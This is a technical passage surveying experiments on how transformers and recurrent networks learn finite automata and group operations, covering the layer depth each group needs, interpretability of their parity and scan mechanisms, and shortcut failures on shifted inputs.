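The constructions so far prove that shallow networks exist. But some need weights that grow with the input, or more units than any computer could hold, so gradient descent might never find anything like them. Liu and colleagues tested this by training transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 semiautomata, using random input strings of length 100.

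The networks followed the design of GPT-2, with vectors of 512 numbers and eight attention heads in each layer. During training, they received the correct state at every position. Every batch contained new strings, and a run used between 600,000 and 5 million of them. Even a machine with two inputs has 2¹⁰⁰ possible strings, so memorising the training data wouldn't have helped.

### Nineteen machines at length 100

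For each of the 19 machines, at least one network got more than 99% of the states right on new strings. The table gives the percentage of correct states in the best of 20 runs for seven of the machines. Liu and colleagues didn't test a bare flip-flop, so the line of nine squares with walls represents the aperiodic machines in the table.

| Machine | Solvable | 2 layers | 3 layers | 6 layers | 8 layers | 10 layers | 13 layers |
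|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line of 9 squares | yes | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Parity | yes | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.5 | 99.7 | 100 | 100 |
| S3 | yes | 27.2 | 47.4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| A4 | yes | 35.4 | 49.1 | 82.3 | 98.0 | 99.1 | 99.7 |
| S4 | yes | 17.6 | 22.0 | 44.8 | 72.5 | 97.1 | 99.9 |
| A5 | no | 23.1 | 32.5 | 98.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| S5 | no | 11.8 | 14.6 | 28.4 | 51.8 | 94.8 | 99.3 |

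The percentages are averages over all 100 positions. A network that tracks the first 20 steps correctly and then guesses scores a little over 20%, so many of the low scores probably come from networks that start correctly and then make errors. A network that scores 99% still gets an average of one state wrong per string, whereas the theorems require every state of every string to be right.

The number of layers needed to pass 99% broadly fits the algebra. The aperiodic machines needed one or two, the commutative groups at most four, and most of the non-commutative groups more than four. The details fit less well, since A4 needed ten layers and A5 needed seven, even though A4 is solvable and A5 isn't.

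This can't be because A4 is harder to compute. The inputs for A4 were the cycles (1 2 3) and (1 2 4), and A5 added (1 2 5). A network that simulates A5 therefore also simulates A4 on strings without the third input. If the seven-layer solution for A5 is correct on all strings, seven layers are enough for A4, and the other three layers only made training easier. Liu and colleagues suggest that A5 may have been easier to learn because a label with 60 possible values is more informative than one with 12.

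The smaller groups don't follow a simple rule either. Models with three layers reached 100% on the group of the eight symmetries of a square but only 47% on S3, which has just six elements. With five layers they reached 100% on S3. Both groups split into two commutative stages. The quaternion group has the same simple factors as the symmetries of a square, three copies of C2, but it needed six layers. Liu and colleagues connect this with the wreath product that their construction needs for the quaternion group, but the wreath product adds width, not depth.

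None of these results contradicts the theorem about solvable machines, which concerns how the required depth changes as T grows, not the depth required at a single length. At length 100, log₂ T is about 7, so a network with 12 or 16 layers has more than enough depth to run an associative scan for any group. Its success on S5 is therefore compatible with the lower bound, and its success on S4 doesn't show that it found a constant-depth solution. Liu and colleagues did not try to distinguish a constant-depth solution from a scan.

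### The best run and the typical run

Liu and colleagues report the best of 20 runs because one success is enough to show that gradient descent can find a shallow solution. But the median scores show that some of the machines that need the least depth in theory were the hardest to learn reliably. With eight layers, the median score was 99.4% on A5 but only 84.9% on parity. With 16 layers, it was 100% on A5 and 59.3% on a pair of independent parity counters.

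Training was also unstable within a run. Accuracy could fall for a while before recovering, or decline after the network had nearly solved the task. Averaging the weights over recent training steps generally helped. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, helped with the symmetries of a square and the quaternion group but made the line of squares harder to learn. Liu and colleagues also got good results for most of the machines on longer strings, but training became too unstable and required too much computation to continue.

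Because of this instability, failure in all 20 runs is weak evidence that a depth is too small. If each run has a 5% chance of finding a solution, all 20 will fail about 36% of the time. Some scores fall as depth increases. On counting modulo 6, the best score was 98.7% with two layers, 75.5% with three and 99.9% with four. On three independent parity counters, it was 100% with ten layers and 80.6% with 16. Extra layers don't reduce what a network can express, so these drops must come from training.

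The smallest depth that passes 99% is therefore at best an upper limit on the depth a machine needs at length 100. We can reasonably conclude from the experiment that seven layers can handle A5 on nearly all random strings of this length with these three inputs, but not that S4 needs 13 layers.

### Hidden states and missing labels

Most applications don't provide the machine's full state, so Liu and colleagues ran a second set of experiments in which the networks received only some function of it. They used strings of length 40, with 16 layers for S5 and eight for the other machines, and took the best of 25 runs.

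| Machine | What the label gives | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nested brackets | the innermost open bracket | 100 |
| Line of 9 squares | whether the agent is at a wall | 100 |
| S5 | the first entry of the permutation | 99.6 |
| Counter modulo 4 | whether the count is 0 | 99.9 |
| Symmetries of a square | the rotation but not the reflection | 100 |

The networks also learned to recognise repetitions of "abab", a language on which Satwik Bhattamishra, Kabir Ahuja and Navin Goyal had reported poor results for transformers in 2020. Success depended largely on the position encoding. Training worked well with sine and cosine encodings, which repeat, but was difficult with an encoding that grows with the position. In one version of the task, every string alternated between a and b, so a network could find the answer from the position alone. In the other, about half the strings were random, and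 the best network still scored 100%.

Transformers had more trouble when some labels were removed altogether. Liu and colleagues went back to strings of length 100 and revealed each state with a fixed probability. As the labels became sparser, transformers kept their accuracy on parity, but their accuracy on S5 fell substantially. A single-layer LSTM kept perfect accuracy on both.

Sparse labels don't change what a network can represent, so the expressivity theorems can't explain this difference. A likely reason is that an LSTM applies the same update at every step, so it has only one transition rule to learn. A transformer has to learn several layers that work together, and the labels at early positions probably help it learn the first of them.

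### Three groups with 60 elements

Comparing A4 with A5 changes the number of states as well as the algebra. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, avoided this problem by using three groups with 60 elements each. C60 is commutative, A4 × C5 is solvable but not commutative, and A5 is not solvable. Every element had its own input symbol, so the three tasks had the same vocabulary, number of possible labels and chance of guessing correctly.

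They trained networks on progressively longer strings and recorded the fewest layers that gave more than 90% accuracy, counting a string as correct only if every label was right. An ordinary recurrent network and a state-space model with full matrices that depend on the input each needed one layer for all three groups at every length tested. Transformers, Mamba and an older diagonal state-space model needed more layers for A5 as the strings got longer, as the theory predicts.

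Transformers and Mamba also needed more and more layers for A4 × C5, which the theory doesn't predict. At a given depth, they did at least as well on A4 × C5 as on A5, so solvability may have helped a little. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal suggest that these networks might be unable to express a constant-depth solution for A4 × C5, or that they might be able to express one but have trouble learning it.

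For transformers, the second explanation is better. A4 splits into C3 followed by C2 × C2, and Liu and colleagues' construction handles each stage with one attention layer. C5 can run in parallel with these stages, so two attention layers are enough at any length if the width and precision can grow with the length. For Mamba, the first explanation holds for long enough sequences, because a model with positive multipliers and fixed precision can't count modulo 3 at every length. But that limit also applies to C60, for which Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal don't report the same growth in depth, so it probably doesn't explain the failures on A4 × C5.

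*Kalman Linear Attention* (2026) repeats the test on A5 with newer models. The linear state-space and attention models again needed more layers for longer sequences. A model built from recurrent layers with a nonlinear update that can still run in parallel needed only one or two layers.

### What a failing network still gets right

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, trained four-layer transformers on the same three groups, again with the running product as a label at every position, and measured accuracy on the final product. At length 128, the networks were right every time on C60, about a quarter of the time on A4 × C5, and about 1 time in 60 on A5, which is no better than guessing.

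The quarter has an algebraic explanation. The largest commutative quotient of A4 × C5 is C3 × C5, which has 15 elements, each corresponding to four elements of the full group. A network can compute the quotient by counting how often each input occurs, regardless of order. If it then guesses among the four possible elements, it is right a quarter of the time. A5's only commutative quotient is the trivial one, so counting gives no information about the product.

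The networks seem to have learned the first stage of the cascade for A4 × C5 but not the second. Accuracy alone can't prove this, but the agreement with the predicted value is hard to explain otherwise. The decomposition therefore predicted which part of the answer the networks would keep. A shallow solution exists for A4 × C5 but, as He and colleagues note, training didn't find it, so solvability didn't predict whether the networks would learn the whole group.

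In these experiments, the practical boundary is between commutative and non-commutative groups. Diagonal state-space models with complex multipliers showed the same boundary in training, learning every commutative group tested but not S3 or A4. Liu and colleagues' transformers learned A4 and S4 at length 100, but they needed ten and 13 layers, respectively, to pass 99% accuracy, which is more than a scan requires.

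### A benchmark with four algebraic levels

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) tests a wider range of machines. It introduces StateBench, a set of tasks at four levels that come from the Krohn–Rhodes decomposition and correspond to statements in a computer program.

| Level | Type of update | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R-trivial | set a constant once | let x = 4 |
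| Aperiodic | overwrite a variable | x = 4, later x = 2 |
| Solvable | update a variable from its own value | x = x + 5 |
| General | assign one variable to another | x = y |

Transformers trained directly on StateBench didn't learn the general level even at the lengths used in training. Networks with recurrent layers learned the first three levels and remained accurate on much longer strings, but generalised only to a limited extent on the fourth. These results mostly follow the algebraic order.

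Recurrent layers with no negative eigenvalues succeeded on the solvable tasks, although earlier theory suggested that they couldn't count modulo a number. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* may explain why, with a proof that a Gated DeltaNet without negative eigenvalues can use rounding to check whether a string of a's has even length. Grazzi and colleagues had assumed exact multiplication in their impossibility proof. The prediction for the solvable level therefore depends on the arithmetic as well as on the group.

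Pretrained language models also become less accurate at the higher levels. Open models with about 7 billion parameters did well on R-trivial tasks, lost accuracy on aperiodic ones and failed completely on the general level. Leading models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI did well on the first two levels but became much less accurate on the last two as the number of updates grew. The comparison can't separate the effect of the algebra from that of the training data, which probably contains far more simple assignments than long chains of swaps.

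The same work proves a new theorem about transformers with precision that grows with log T and attention that averages over the highest-scoring positions. For each solvable machine, a single transformer of fixed depth works at every length, whereas Liu and colleagues use a different network for each length. The construction uses one layer for a flip-flop and eight for a counter modulo a prime, and the depths add up along the cascade. S4 has four simple factors, so it needs 32 layers under this construction, compared with three attention layers in Liu and colleagues' construction. In training, the best network first passed 99% accuracy at 13 layers. The decomposition shows that a constant depth exists but doesn't by itself determine what that depth is.

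### How the required depth grows

A scan should need one more layer, or a fixed number of layers, each time the input doubles in length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, checked this by training transformers with 6 to 24 layers on A5. For each network, they measured n, the last position at which it still gave the right running product at least 95% of the time. The best networks at each depth d fitted the line

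d = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8,

with an r² of 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The line gives about 23 steps for six layers, 55 for 12 layers and 313 for 24 layers.

Adding width helped much less than adding depth. With six layers, the results fitted n = 7.2 log₂ w − 41.7, where n is the number of steps tracked and w is the width, so doubling the width added about seven steps. If the trend continued, a six-layer network would need a width of about 840,000 to track 100 steps. The theory also predicts this contrast between depth and width if TC0 and NC1 differ.

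Merrill and Sabharwal couldn't get their networks to learn long strings directly, so they started with strings of length 2 and doubled the length in stages. They attribute the difficulty to errors at later positions, which mostly add noise to the gradient until the network gets the early positions right. Liu and colleagues trained directly on strings of length 100, but their A5 task had only three possible inputs, compared with 60 here. With three inputs, there are 177,147 possible blocks of 11 steps, fewer than the 216,000 possible blocks of three steps with 60 inputs. A shallow network can therefore combine more steps at once in the three-input version.

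He and colleagues also measured how far transformers could track A5, using all 60 inputs. The table compares their results with Merrill and Sabharwal's line and with a scan that combines two blocks in each layer.

| Layers | Scan | He and colleagues | Merrill and Sabharwal's line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | about 8 | – |
| 4 | 16 | about 30 | – |
| 8 | 256 | about 110 | 31 |
| 24 | about 17 million | – | 313 |

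He and colleagues' networks with two and four layers tracked more steps than the scan does at those depths, so some layers must have combined more than two blocks. The eight-layer networks tracked fewer than the scan's 256 steps, but the longest test strings had 128 elements, so the tests could not have shown 256. They still tracked more than three times as many steps as Merrill and Sabharwal's line gives for that depth. The figure of 4.8 layers per doubling therefore depends heavily on how the networks were trained and isn't a constant of A5.

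Merrill and Sabharwal compare the fitted slope of 4.8 layers per doubling of string length with their own construction, which uses four layers per doubling plus five more. The slopes are close, but the total depths differ. For strings of length 128, the construction needs 33 layers, the fitted line gives about 18, and Liu and colleagues' scan needs seven. The line is also fitted to the best of only three to eight runs at each depth. The deepest networks, with 24 layers, had the most runs, which would make them look slightly better.

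Other training setups have given much worse results. In *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026), a transformer of fixed depth learned to predict the final product in S5 only for strings of up to six permutations. From length 12 it did no better than chance, even with eight times as much training. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) reports that transformers learn largely separate solutions to S5 for different string lengths. A network running a scan could reuse most of its layers when the length doubled, so the separate solutions are some evidence that networks don't always learn a scan.

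*The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) takes Merrill and Sabharwal's results as a sign that training may need logarithmic depth for some automata. This is plausible for A5, where theory also suggests it. But Merrill and Sabharwal didn't include a solvable group, so their experiment can't show whether the required depth stops growing when a constant-depth solution exists. The results for A4 × C5 suggest it might keep growing. A more direct test would repeat the depth experiment on A4 × C5 with strings several hundred elements long. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) raises the question of when gradient descent favours a shortcut based on the group's structure over step-by-step or parallel composition.

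## Which algorithm does a trained transformer use?

Accuracy alone can't show which algorithm a network has learned. A 12-layer transformer that tracks S3 correctly for 100 steps could be running the two-stage cascade, a scan or something else. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) examined the internal vectors of transformers trained on S3 and S5 and found two algorithms. Both use a scan, but one computes the parity of the product first.

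### Four possible algorithms

In the task, the network reads a sequence of permutations and outputs the running product after each one. The *sequential* algorithm adds one permutation per layer, so layer t completes the product at position t. The *associative* algorithm is the scan from the section on depth, and it doubles the number of inputs each position covers with every layer. The *parallel* algorithm completes all the products after a fixed number of layers, which is possible for S3 because it is solvable, but probably not for S5.

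The *parity-associative* algorithm uses a fixed number of layers to compute whether each running product is even or odd, which rules out half the states, and a scan to determine which of the remaining states is correct. Li and colleagues knew of no earlier proposal for this algorithm.

They used two methods to tell the four apart. In *probing*, they froze the trained network and trained a linear classifier to read the running product, or only its parity, from the vectors at one layer. A successful probe shows that a vector contains the information, but not that later layers use it.

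*Activation patching* tests whether they do. Li, Guo and Andreas took pairs of sequences that differed only in the first permutation. They ran the network on one sequence and saved its vectors, then ran it on the other, replacing the vectors at positions 1 to t in one layer with the saved ones. If the network gives the answer for the saved sequence, the replaced vectors contained everything about the first permutation that the later layers needed. They repeated this for every layer and every t.

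In a scan over eight inputs, the effect of input 1 on the last position passes through position 2 after layer 1 and position 4 after layer 2, and it reaches position 8 after layer 3. Restoring two positions is therefore enough after layer 1, and restoring four is enough after layer 2, but all eight must be restored after layer 3. In the sequential algorithm, the effect moves only one position per layer. The table gives the expected pattern, or *signature*, of each algorithm.

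| Algorithm | Positions to restore | Positions where a probe finds the product | Positions where a probe finds the parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | one more per layer | one more per layer | one more per layer, or none |
| Parallel | all, after a fixed number of layers | all, after a fixed number of layers | all, after a fixed number of layers |
| Associative | double with each layer | double with each layer | double with each layer, or none |
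| Parity-associative | a mixture | double with each layer | all, after a fixed number of layers |

The mixture in the last row depends on the pair of sequences. If their final products have the same parity, patching gives the same pattern as a scan. If the parities differ, the last position already contains the wrong parity after the early layers, and restoring earlier positions recovers only the rest of the answer. Averaged over both kinds of pair, patching restores about half of the correct answer in a middle region.

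A network could show one of these signatures without running the algorithm exactly. The signatures are better at ruling algorithms out.

### Two mechanisms

Li and colleagues generated a million sequences of 100 permutations for each group and kept 10% for analysis. In most experiments they started from Pythia-160M, an open 12-layer language model pretrained on general text. They also trained GPT-2 models and Pythia models of other sizes, some from random weights.

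The patching and probing results fell into two clusters, one matching the associative signature and the other the parity-associative signature. Neither the sequential nor the parallel signature appeared. Patching and probing always identified the same mechanism in a given network. Two training runs that differed only in the order of the data could produce different mechanisms.

In the parity-associative networks, patching located the parity computation at around layers 3 to 5, and probes detected it slightly earlier. On S3, the probe gave the correct state a probability of about one third from roughly the second layer on. This is expected if the vector contains only the parity, since S3 has three states of each parity.

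Attention heads provided separate evidence. The parity of a product depends only on how many of its factors are odd, so a head that attends to the odd permutations can supply that count. Li, Guo and Andreas scored each head by the share of sequence lengths at which it gave significantly more attention to odd permutations than to even ones. On S3, the two highest scores in a parity-associative network were 90% and 86%, while no head in an associative network scored above 4%. On S5, the two highest were 84% and 81%, compared with a maximum of 6% in an associative network. These *parity heads* were all in the first four layers, and some covered only part of the sequence, such as the middle or the end.

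In the associative networks, the strongest attention links formed a tree that reached further back with each layer, as a scan requires. The tree had redundant and crossing links, and Li and colleagues suspect it is several trees on top of each other.

The two mechanisms also fail differently on long inputs. Both kinds of network were almost perfect up to a length close to that of the training sequences, and then their accuracy fell steeply. The *cutoff length* is the length at which accuracy drops below 98%. Associative networks had the same cutoff for the parity and the full state, while parity-associative networks had a longer cutoff for the parity, so they must compute the two at least partly separately. Associative networks generally stayed accurate on longer sequences than parity-associative networks did.

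The difference appears early in training. Associative networks improved on parity and on the full state together. Parity-associative networks learned the parity for all 100 positions before they learned the states, and they tended to converge more slowly and to a higher loss. In one experiment, five networks trained on S3 with sequences that grew from 10 to 25, 50 and 100 permutations. All five handled the first 25 positions perfectly. The two mechanisms became distinguishable only when the length rose to 50, which the associative networks handled without difficulty.

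### What decides between them

Model size had little effect on which mechanism the model learned. Architecture and earlier training mattered much more, as the table shows for S3.

| Model | Training before the S3 task | Mechanism learned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | none, or general text | about half of each |
| Pythia | none | mostly parity-associative |
| Pythia | general text | mostly associative |
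| GPT-2 and Pythia | predicting the parity of a sequence | parity-associative |
| GPT-2 and Pythia | predicting the next symbol in artificial documents with topics | always associative |
| GPT-2 and Pythia | predicting random symbols | no change from the usual proportions |

The documents with topics were sequences of S3 elements in which some elements tended to occur together, with no products to compute. The parity task was enough to steer pretrained Pythia models away from the associative mechanism, which they otherwise tended to learn.

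All of these networks learned the same group, so the algebra of S3 can at most describe the available algorithms, and can't explain why one network computes the parity first and another doesn't.

### How much of the cascade is there?

The two-stage cascade for S3 begins with a swap bit, which is the parity. The parity-associative networks therefore compute the quotient C2 before the rest, as the Krohn–Rhodes decomposition would suggest. Li and colleagues describe parity as a heuristic that narrows down the answer, not as a stage of a decomposition, so this comparison goes beyond their paper.

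The networks match the decomposition only in its first stage. The second stage, a counter modulo 3, could also run in a fixed number of layers, but the networks appear to have used a scan for it. A scan is the natural choice on S5, because a constant-depth method probably doesn't exist. The networks treated the two groups alike, although S5, unlike the other group, is not solvable.

These networks had enough layers that they didn't need a parallel algorithm, since Pythia-160M has 12 and a scan over 100 inputs needs only seven. Its absence is therefore weak evidence about what a shallower network would learn. Liu and colleagues' transformers reached 100% on S3 at this length with only five layers, too few for a scan that combines two blocks at a time. Probing and patching those networks would be a better test, though they could still complete a scan if their layers combined more than two blocks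 at a time.

The parity stage may also have a simpler explanation. Parity needs only one evenly spread attention head and halves the number of possible answers, so gradient descent might find it early whether or not anything like a cascade follows. The two explanations would be easier to tell apart on other groups. The largest commutative quotient of A4 is C3, so a network that follows the decomposition should learn a count modulo 3 first. A5 has no quotient to learn first, so only the associative mechanism should appear.

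The geometry of the internal vectors looks more like the cascade than the computation does. Near the last layer of the parity-associative networks for S3, one direction in the vectors gives the parity. At right angles to that direction, the states form three clusters, each with one even and one odd state, so the six states sit at the corners of a triangular prism. The cascade for S3 has the same structure, since each value of the first entry k belongs to one rising arrangement and one falling one.

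However, the prism is weaker evidence than it seems. Different networks paired the states differently, which Li and colleagues suggest may reflect different choices of generators for the group. But there are only six ways to pair the three even states with the three odd ones. In each, either the paired arrangements always have the same object in one particular place, or they always have one particular object in the same place. Any encoding that combines parity with three such pairs will therefore look algebraically structured. The final encoding also doesn't show how the earlier layers computed it.

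For S5, parity again had its own direction, and the other dimensions showed four clusters based on the position of object 1, with positions 4 and 5 sharing a cluster. This grouping does not correspond to any of the simple factors, because a machine that tracks one object still has all of S5 as its group.

In another experiment, Li, Guo and Andreas penalized networks during training unless a linear classifier could read the parity from an early layer. All of these networks learned the parity-associative mechanism. They generally stayed accurate for longer if the same layer also had to preserve the original permutation, which suggests that the later layers need the individual permutations as well as the parity.

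### Attention on other automata

Liu and colleagues looked briefly inside a network trained on the line of squares with walls. A head in the first layer spread its attention evenly over all earlier positions, which is how their two-layer construction adds up the moves. In the fourth layer, one head attended to positions where the agent had been at the left wall, and another did the same for the right wall. The construction also has to find the latest visit to a wall, so the network seems to contain the main steps, although the wall detectors were in a later layer than necessary.

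The evidence consists of attention patterns, and Liu and colleagues don't claim that the network implements their construction. They could interpret only a few simple models. If this interpretation is right, the network departs from Krohn–Rhodes more clearly than the S3 networks do, because it starts with a running sum, which no cascade of flip-flops for the line contains.

In *Can Small Transformers Learn the Language of Coxeter Groups?*, Grigsby, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on the symmetries of a tiling of the plane by equilateral triangles. These symmetries form an infinite group generated by three reflections, and a known finite automaton can process words written in those reflections. One task was to predict which reflections can begin a shortest word for a given symmetry.

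The network's attention concentrated on the first few letters of words in a standard form. This observation led Grigsby and colleagues to prove that the first six letters always determine the answer. The network was nearly perfect on words of up to 36 letters, and it remained accurate when they hid every letter after the fifth. A network therefore may not need to run an automaton for a task even when one exists.

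### Networks that multiply two elements

The most detailed work on networks and groups studies a smaller problem, in which the network receives two elements a and b and has to output their product ab. These networks show how a network divides up a group when it has to learn the multiplication table. They can't show how a transformer handles a long sequence, because with only two inputs there is nothing to scan.

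In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that such networks use representations. A *representation* ρ assigns a matrix to every group element so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab), and it is *irreducible* if it doesn't split into smaller representations. S5 has a one-dimensional *sign* representation, which gives +1 to even permutations and −1 to odd ones. Its four-dimensional *standard* representation comes from permuting five coordinates and leaving out the direction in which all five are equal.

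The proposed algorithm has three steps:

1. Look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab).
3. Score each possible answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹).

The trace is largest when the product is the identity matrix, which happens when c = ab. In a counter modulo n, for example, the matrices are rotations, and the score is 2 cos(θ(a + b − c)) for some angle θ. The score peaks when c is the sum of a and b. Earlier work found this calculation in networks trained on addition modulo 113.

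Chughtai and colleagues found that the scores for the sign and standard representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the outputs of their main network for S5. Of the 128 hidden neurons, 7 worked with the sign representation, 119 with the standard one, and 2 were always off. Removing the part of the neurons' activity that corresponded to ρ(ab) in the standard representation raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Yet this part accounted for only 11% of the variance of the standard neurons, and the analysis didn't explain how the neurons do the multiplication.

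Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the setup on S5 and S6 but found no evidence, apart from the sign, that the networks multiply matrices. Instead, each neuron's inputs were almost constant on the cosets (the sets gH or Hg) of some subgroup H.

A typical neuron tests whether the product moves object x to place y. Suppose permutation b acts first and puts x in place i, while a moves whatever is in place j to place y. The product moves x to y exactly when i = j. The neuron assigns the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five places and subtracts the number for i from the number for j, which gives zero when the places match. A ReLU sets negative results to zero, so a second neuron computes the same difference with the opposite sign. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pair of object and place, identify any permutation in S5.

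Over 99% of the neurons in 228 networks varied less within cosets than overall, most by a factor of more than a million. Targeted changes also had the predicted effects. Reversing the sign of one input destroyed the cancellation and reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing both left accuracy at 100%. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value, which responds to a mismatch in either direction, lowered the loss.

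### How these divisions differ from simple factors

Both explanations divide S5 into parts, but not the parts in the Krohn–Rhodes decomposition.

| Way of dividing S5 | Parts | How they combine |
|---|---|---|
| Simple factors | C2 and A5 | in a chain, where the second stage uses the state of the first |
| Representations | six nontrivial irreducible representations, of dimensions 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6 | side by side, with their scores added |
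| Cosets | tests such as "does x go to y?" | side by side, with many tests narrowing down the answer |

Only parity appears in all three descriptions, as the quotient C2, the sign representation and the test for which coset of A5 contains the product. Stander and colleagues found at least two neurons for it in every network. None of the other proper subgroups in their circuits is normal, so their cosets don't multiply consistently and can't form a stage in a cascade. The difference is largest for A5, which has no factors except itself but has four nontrivial irreducible representations. Each representation distinguishes all the elements of A5, so the four together don't split the group into smaller parts.

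Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, showed that the two explanations describe different aspects of the same structure. The matrices of some representations permute a finite set of points. For the standard representation of S5, these are five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. In a network trained on A5, they are the corners of an icosahedron.

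Each neuron uses a pair of these points. Its inputs come from a single representation, as Chughtai and colleagues observed, and are constant on the cosets of the subgroup that leaves a point fixed, as Stander and colleagues observed. The new account explains why networks learn the standard representation of S5 more often than another representation of the same dimension. The standard one needs only five points, and therefore at least 25 neurons, while the other needs ten points and 100 neurons.

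Wu and colleagues then tested the explanations by turning them into proofs. If an explanation is complete, a program should be able to use it to guarantee a network's accuracy without trying every pair of inputs. They trained 100 networks on S5. Using their own explanation, they could guarantee an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time needed to test every pair. Using the coset explanation, they could not guarantee an accuracy above zero for any network.

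For about half of the networks, the new explanation gave no useful guarantee either. In many of these cases, the team found specific ways the network departed from the proposed structure. The lack of a guarantee doesn't prove that an explanation is wrong, since the program's assumptions may be too cautious. But successful interventions are limited evidence too. When the team repeated the tests of Stander and colleagues on a network that couldn't have been using the coset algorithm, the effects were in the same direction as before. This is a reason for caution about the much larger networks trained on S3 and S5 sequences, where the evidence is mostly signatures.

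### Why the commutative part comes first

Chughtai and colleagues found that networks consistently learned the sign representation early, although the order of the others varied. *Sequential Group Composition* offers a theoretical reason that also applies to longer sequences. It proves that two-layer networks with very small initial weights learn one irreducible representation at a time. If the encoding gives all representations equal strength, the advantage of a real representation of dimension n is proportional to

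1 / n^((k−1)/2),

where k is the number of elements to multiply. For S5, the sign representation has twice the advantage of the standard one when k is 2, and 512 times when k is 10.

One-dimensional representations consist of ordinary numbers, which commute, so they can't distinguish ab from ba. Together they describe exactly the largest commutative quotient of the group. A network biased towards low-dimensional representations would therefore tend to learn this quotient first. The same bias would explain why some transformers learned the parity before the full state, and why those in He and colleagues' experiments seemed to have learned only the commutative quotient of A4 × C5. This explanation doesn't require any tendency to build a cascade. The proof covers two-layer networks with polynomial activations, so extending it to transformers is a conjecture.

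Such shallow networks also need many more neurons for longer sequences. For a counter modulo 10, the construction needs 30 neurons to add two numbers and 28,160 to add ten. Recurrent networks avoid this growth by combining one element at a time. In networks trained on pairs of equal counters, the recurrent weights became approximately block-diagonal, with one block for each representation. The blocks run in parallel, without the connections from earlier to later stages that a cascade of a non-commutative group requires. *Sequential Group Composition* doesn't establish whether deep transformers do something similar. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) studies how representations emerge during training on arbitrary finite groups.

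### When multiplication loses information

Every operation in these groups can be undone, so none of the networks had to learn a reset. In *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer transformers on multiplication modulo numbers that aren't prime, where multiplying by some numbers loses information. Modulo 6, for example, multiplying by 2 sends both 1 and 4 to 2, and no later multiplication can recover which one it was.

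The numbers modulo 6 fall into the classes {1, 5}, {2, 4}, {3} and {0}, according to their greatest common divisor with 6. Each class is a group under multiplication, with its own identity. In {2, 4} the identity is 4, because 4 × 2 = 2 and 4 × 4 = 4 modulo 6. The proposed algorithm first finds the class of the product and then applies the representation method inside that class, using its identity and inverses.

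The main experiment used the modulus 165, which gives eight classes. In every class large enough to test, a few frequencies explained over 94% of the structure in the network's input vectors. Attention also depended on the class, and the local representations explained much of the outputs. The results fit the proposed algorithm, but the detailed analysis covers mainly one network, which multiplies only two numbers at a time.

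This study comes closest of these to the full Krohn–Rhodes theorem, because the operation combines groups with irreversible steps. If no prime divides the modulus twice, the class of a product depends only on the classes of its factors. The classes therefore form a coarser, aperiodic machine, which could be the first stage of a cascade, with the groups after it. The cascade for the toggle-and-reset machine had the opposite order, and the theorem allows both.

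## Why do learned shortcuts fail on shifted or longer inputs?

A transformer can follow an automaton almost perfectly on strings like those in its training data and still fail on other strings of the same length. For example, the one-layer shortcut for parity adds up the toggles and then looks up whether the total is odd or even, although parity can be tracked without counting them. The transformer can only learn this lookup for totals that appear in the training strings.

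Suppose the training strings have 100 symbols, each equally likely to be 1 ("toggle") or 0 ("do nothing"). The number of ones averages 50, with a standard deviation of 5. Only about one string in 1.8 billion has 80 or more ones, so 5 million training strings would almost certainly include no such string. Now suppose each symbol in the test strings is 1 with probability 0.9. The average number of ones rises to 90, and more than 99.9% of the strings have at least 80. The automaton and the string length have not changed, but nearly every test string has a total that never occurred in training.

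Errors should accumulate along the string, since the network outputs a state at every position. Running totals of 65 or more are rare in training, and in these test strings the total usually passes 65 at around position 72.

### Unfamiliar totals

Liu and colleagues tested this explanation on parity with strings of 40 symbols. They trained transformers on strings with ones and zeros equally likely, then tested them with the probability of a one ranging from 0.05 to 0.95. Accuracy fell sharply as the probability moved away from 0.5, while a one-layer LSTM stayed perfect throughout. When they grouped the test strings by number of ones, the transformers did worse on counts that were rarer in training.

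The transformers did worse on low totals than on high ones, which doesn't fit the simplest version of the explanation, because every training string passes through low totals near its start. Liu and colleagues suggest that the networks had learned to associate totals with positions. In training, a total of 3 usually occurs within the first ten symbols or so, but in a test string with few ones it can occur at position 40. Adding a random number to all the positions during training greatly improved accuracy on low totals, which supports this idea. We should also expect some dependence on position because ordinary attention produces an average, and the network needs the position to turn that average into a total.

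The results raise a problem for the algebraic description. A counter that goes up to T and then stays there has a semigroup with no nontrivial group, because further toggles change nothing once it reaches T. Yet its state gives the correct parity for every string of up to T symbols. The rule that flip-flops alone can't count modulo 2 applies only to machines that must work at every length. A network that is accurate at length 40 may therefore contain no working copy of the group C2, and the errors on unfamiliar totals suggest that these networks didn't contain one.

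In *Thinking Fast with Transformers*, Liu, Ash and colleagues suggest a periodic activation as a remedy, because it could give the right remainder for totals of any size. This would build part of the modular counter into the network instead of having the network learn it during training.

Elsewhere in machine learning, "shortcut" usually means a misleading pattern that happens to work on the training data. Liu and colleagues use the word for a shallow computation, but they say that a shallow computation the network has only partly learned behaves like a misleading pattern.

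### Longer strings

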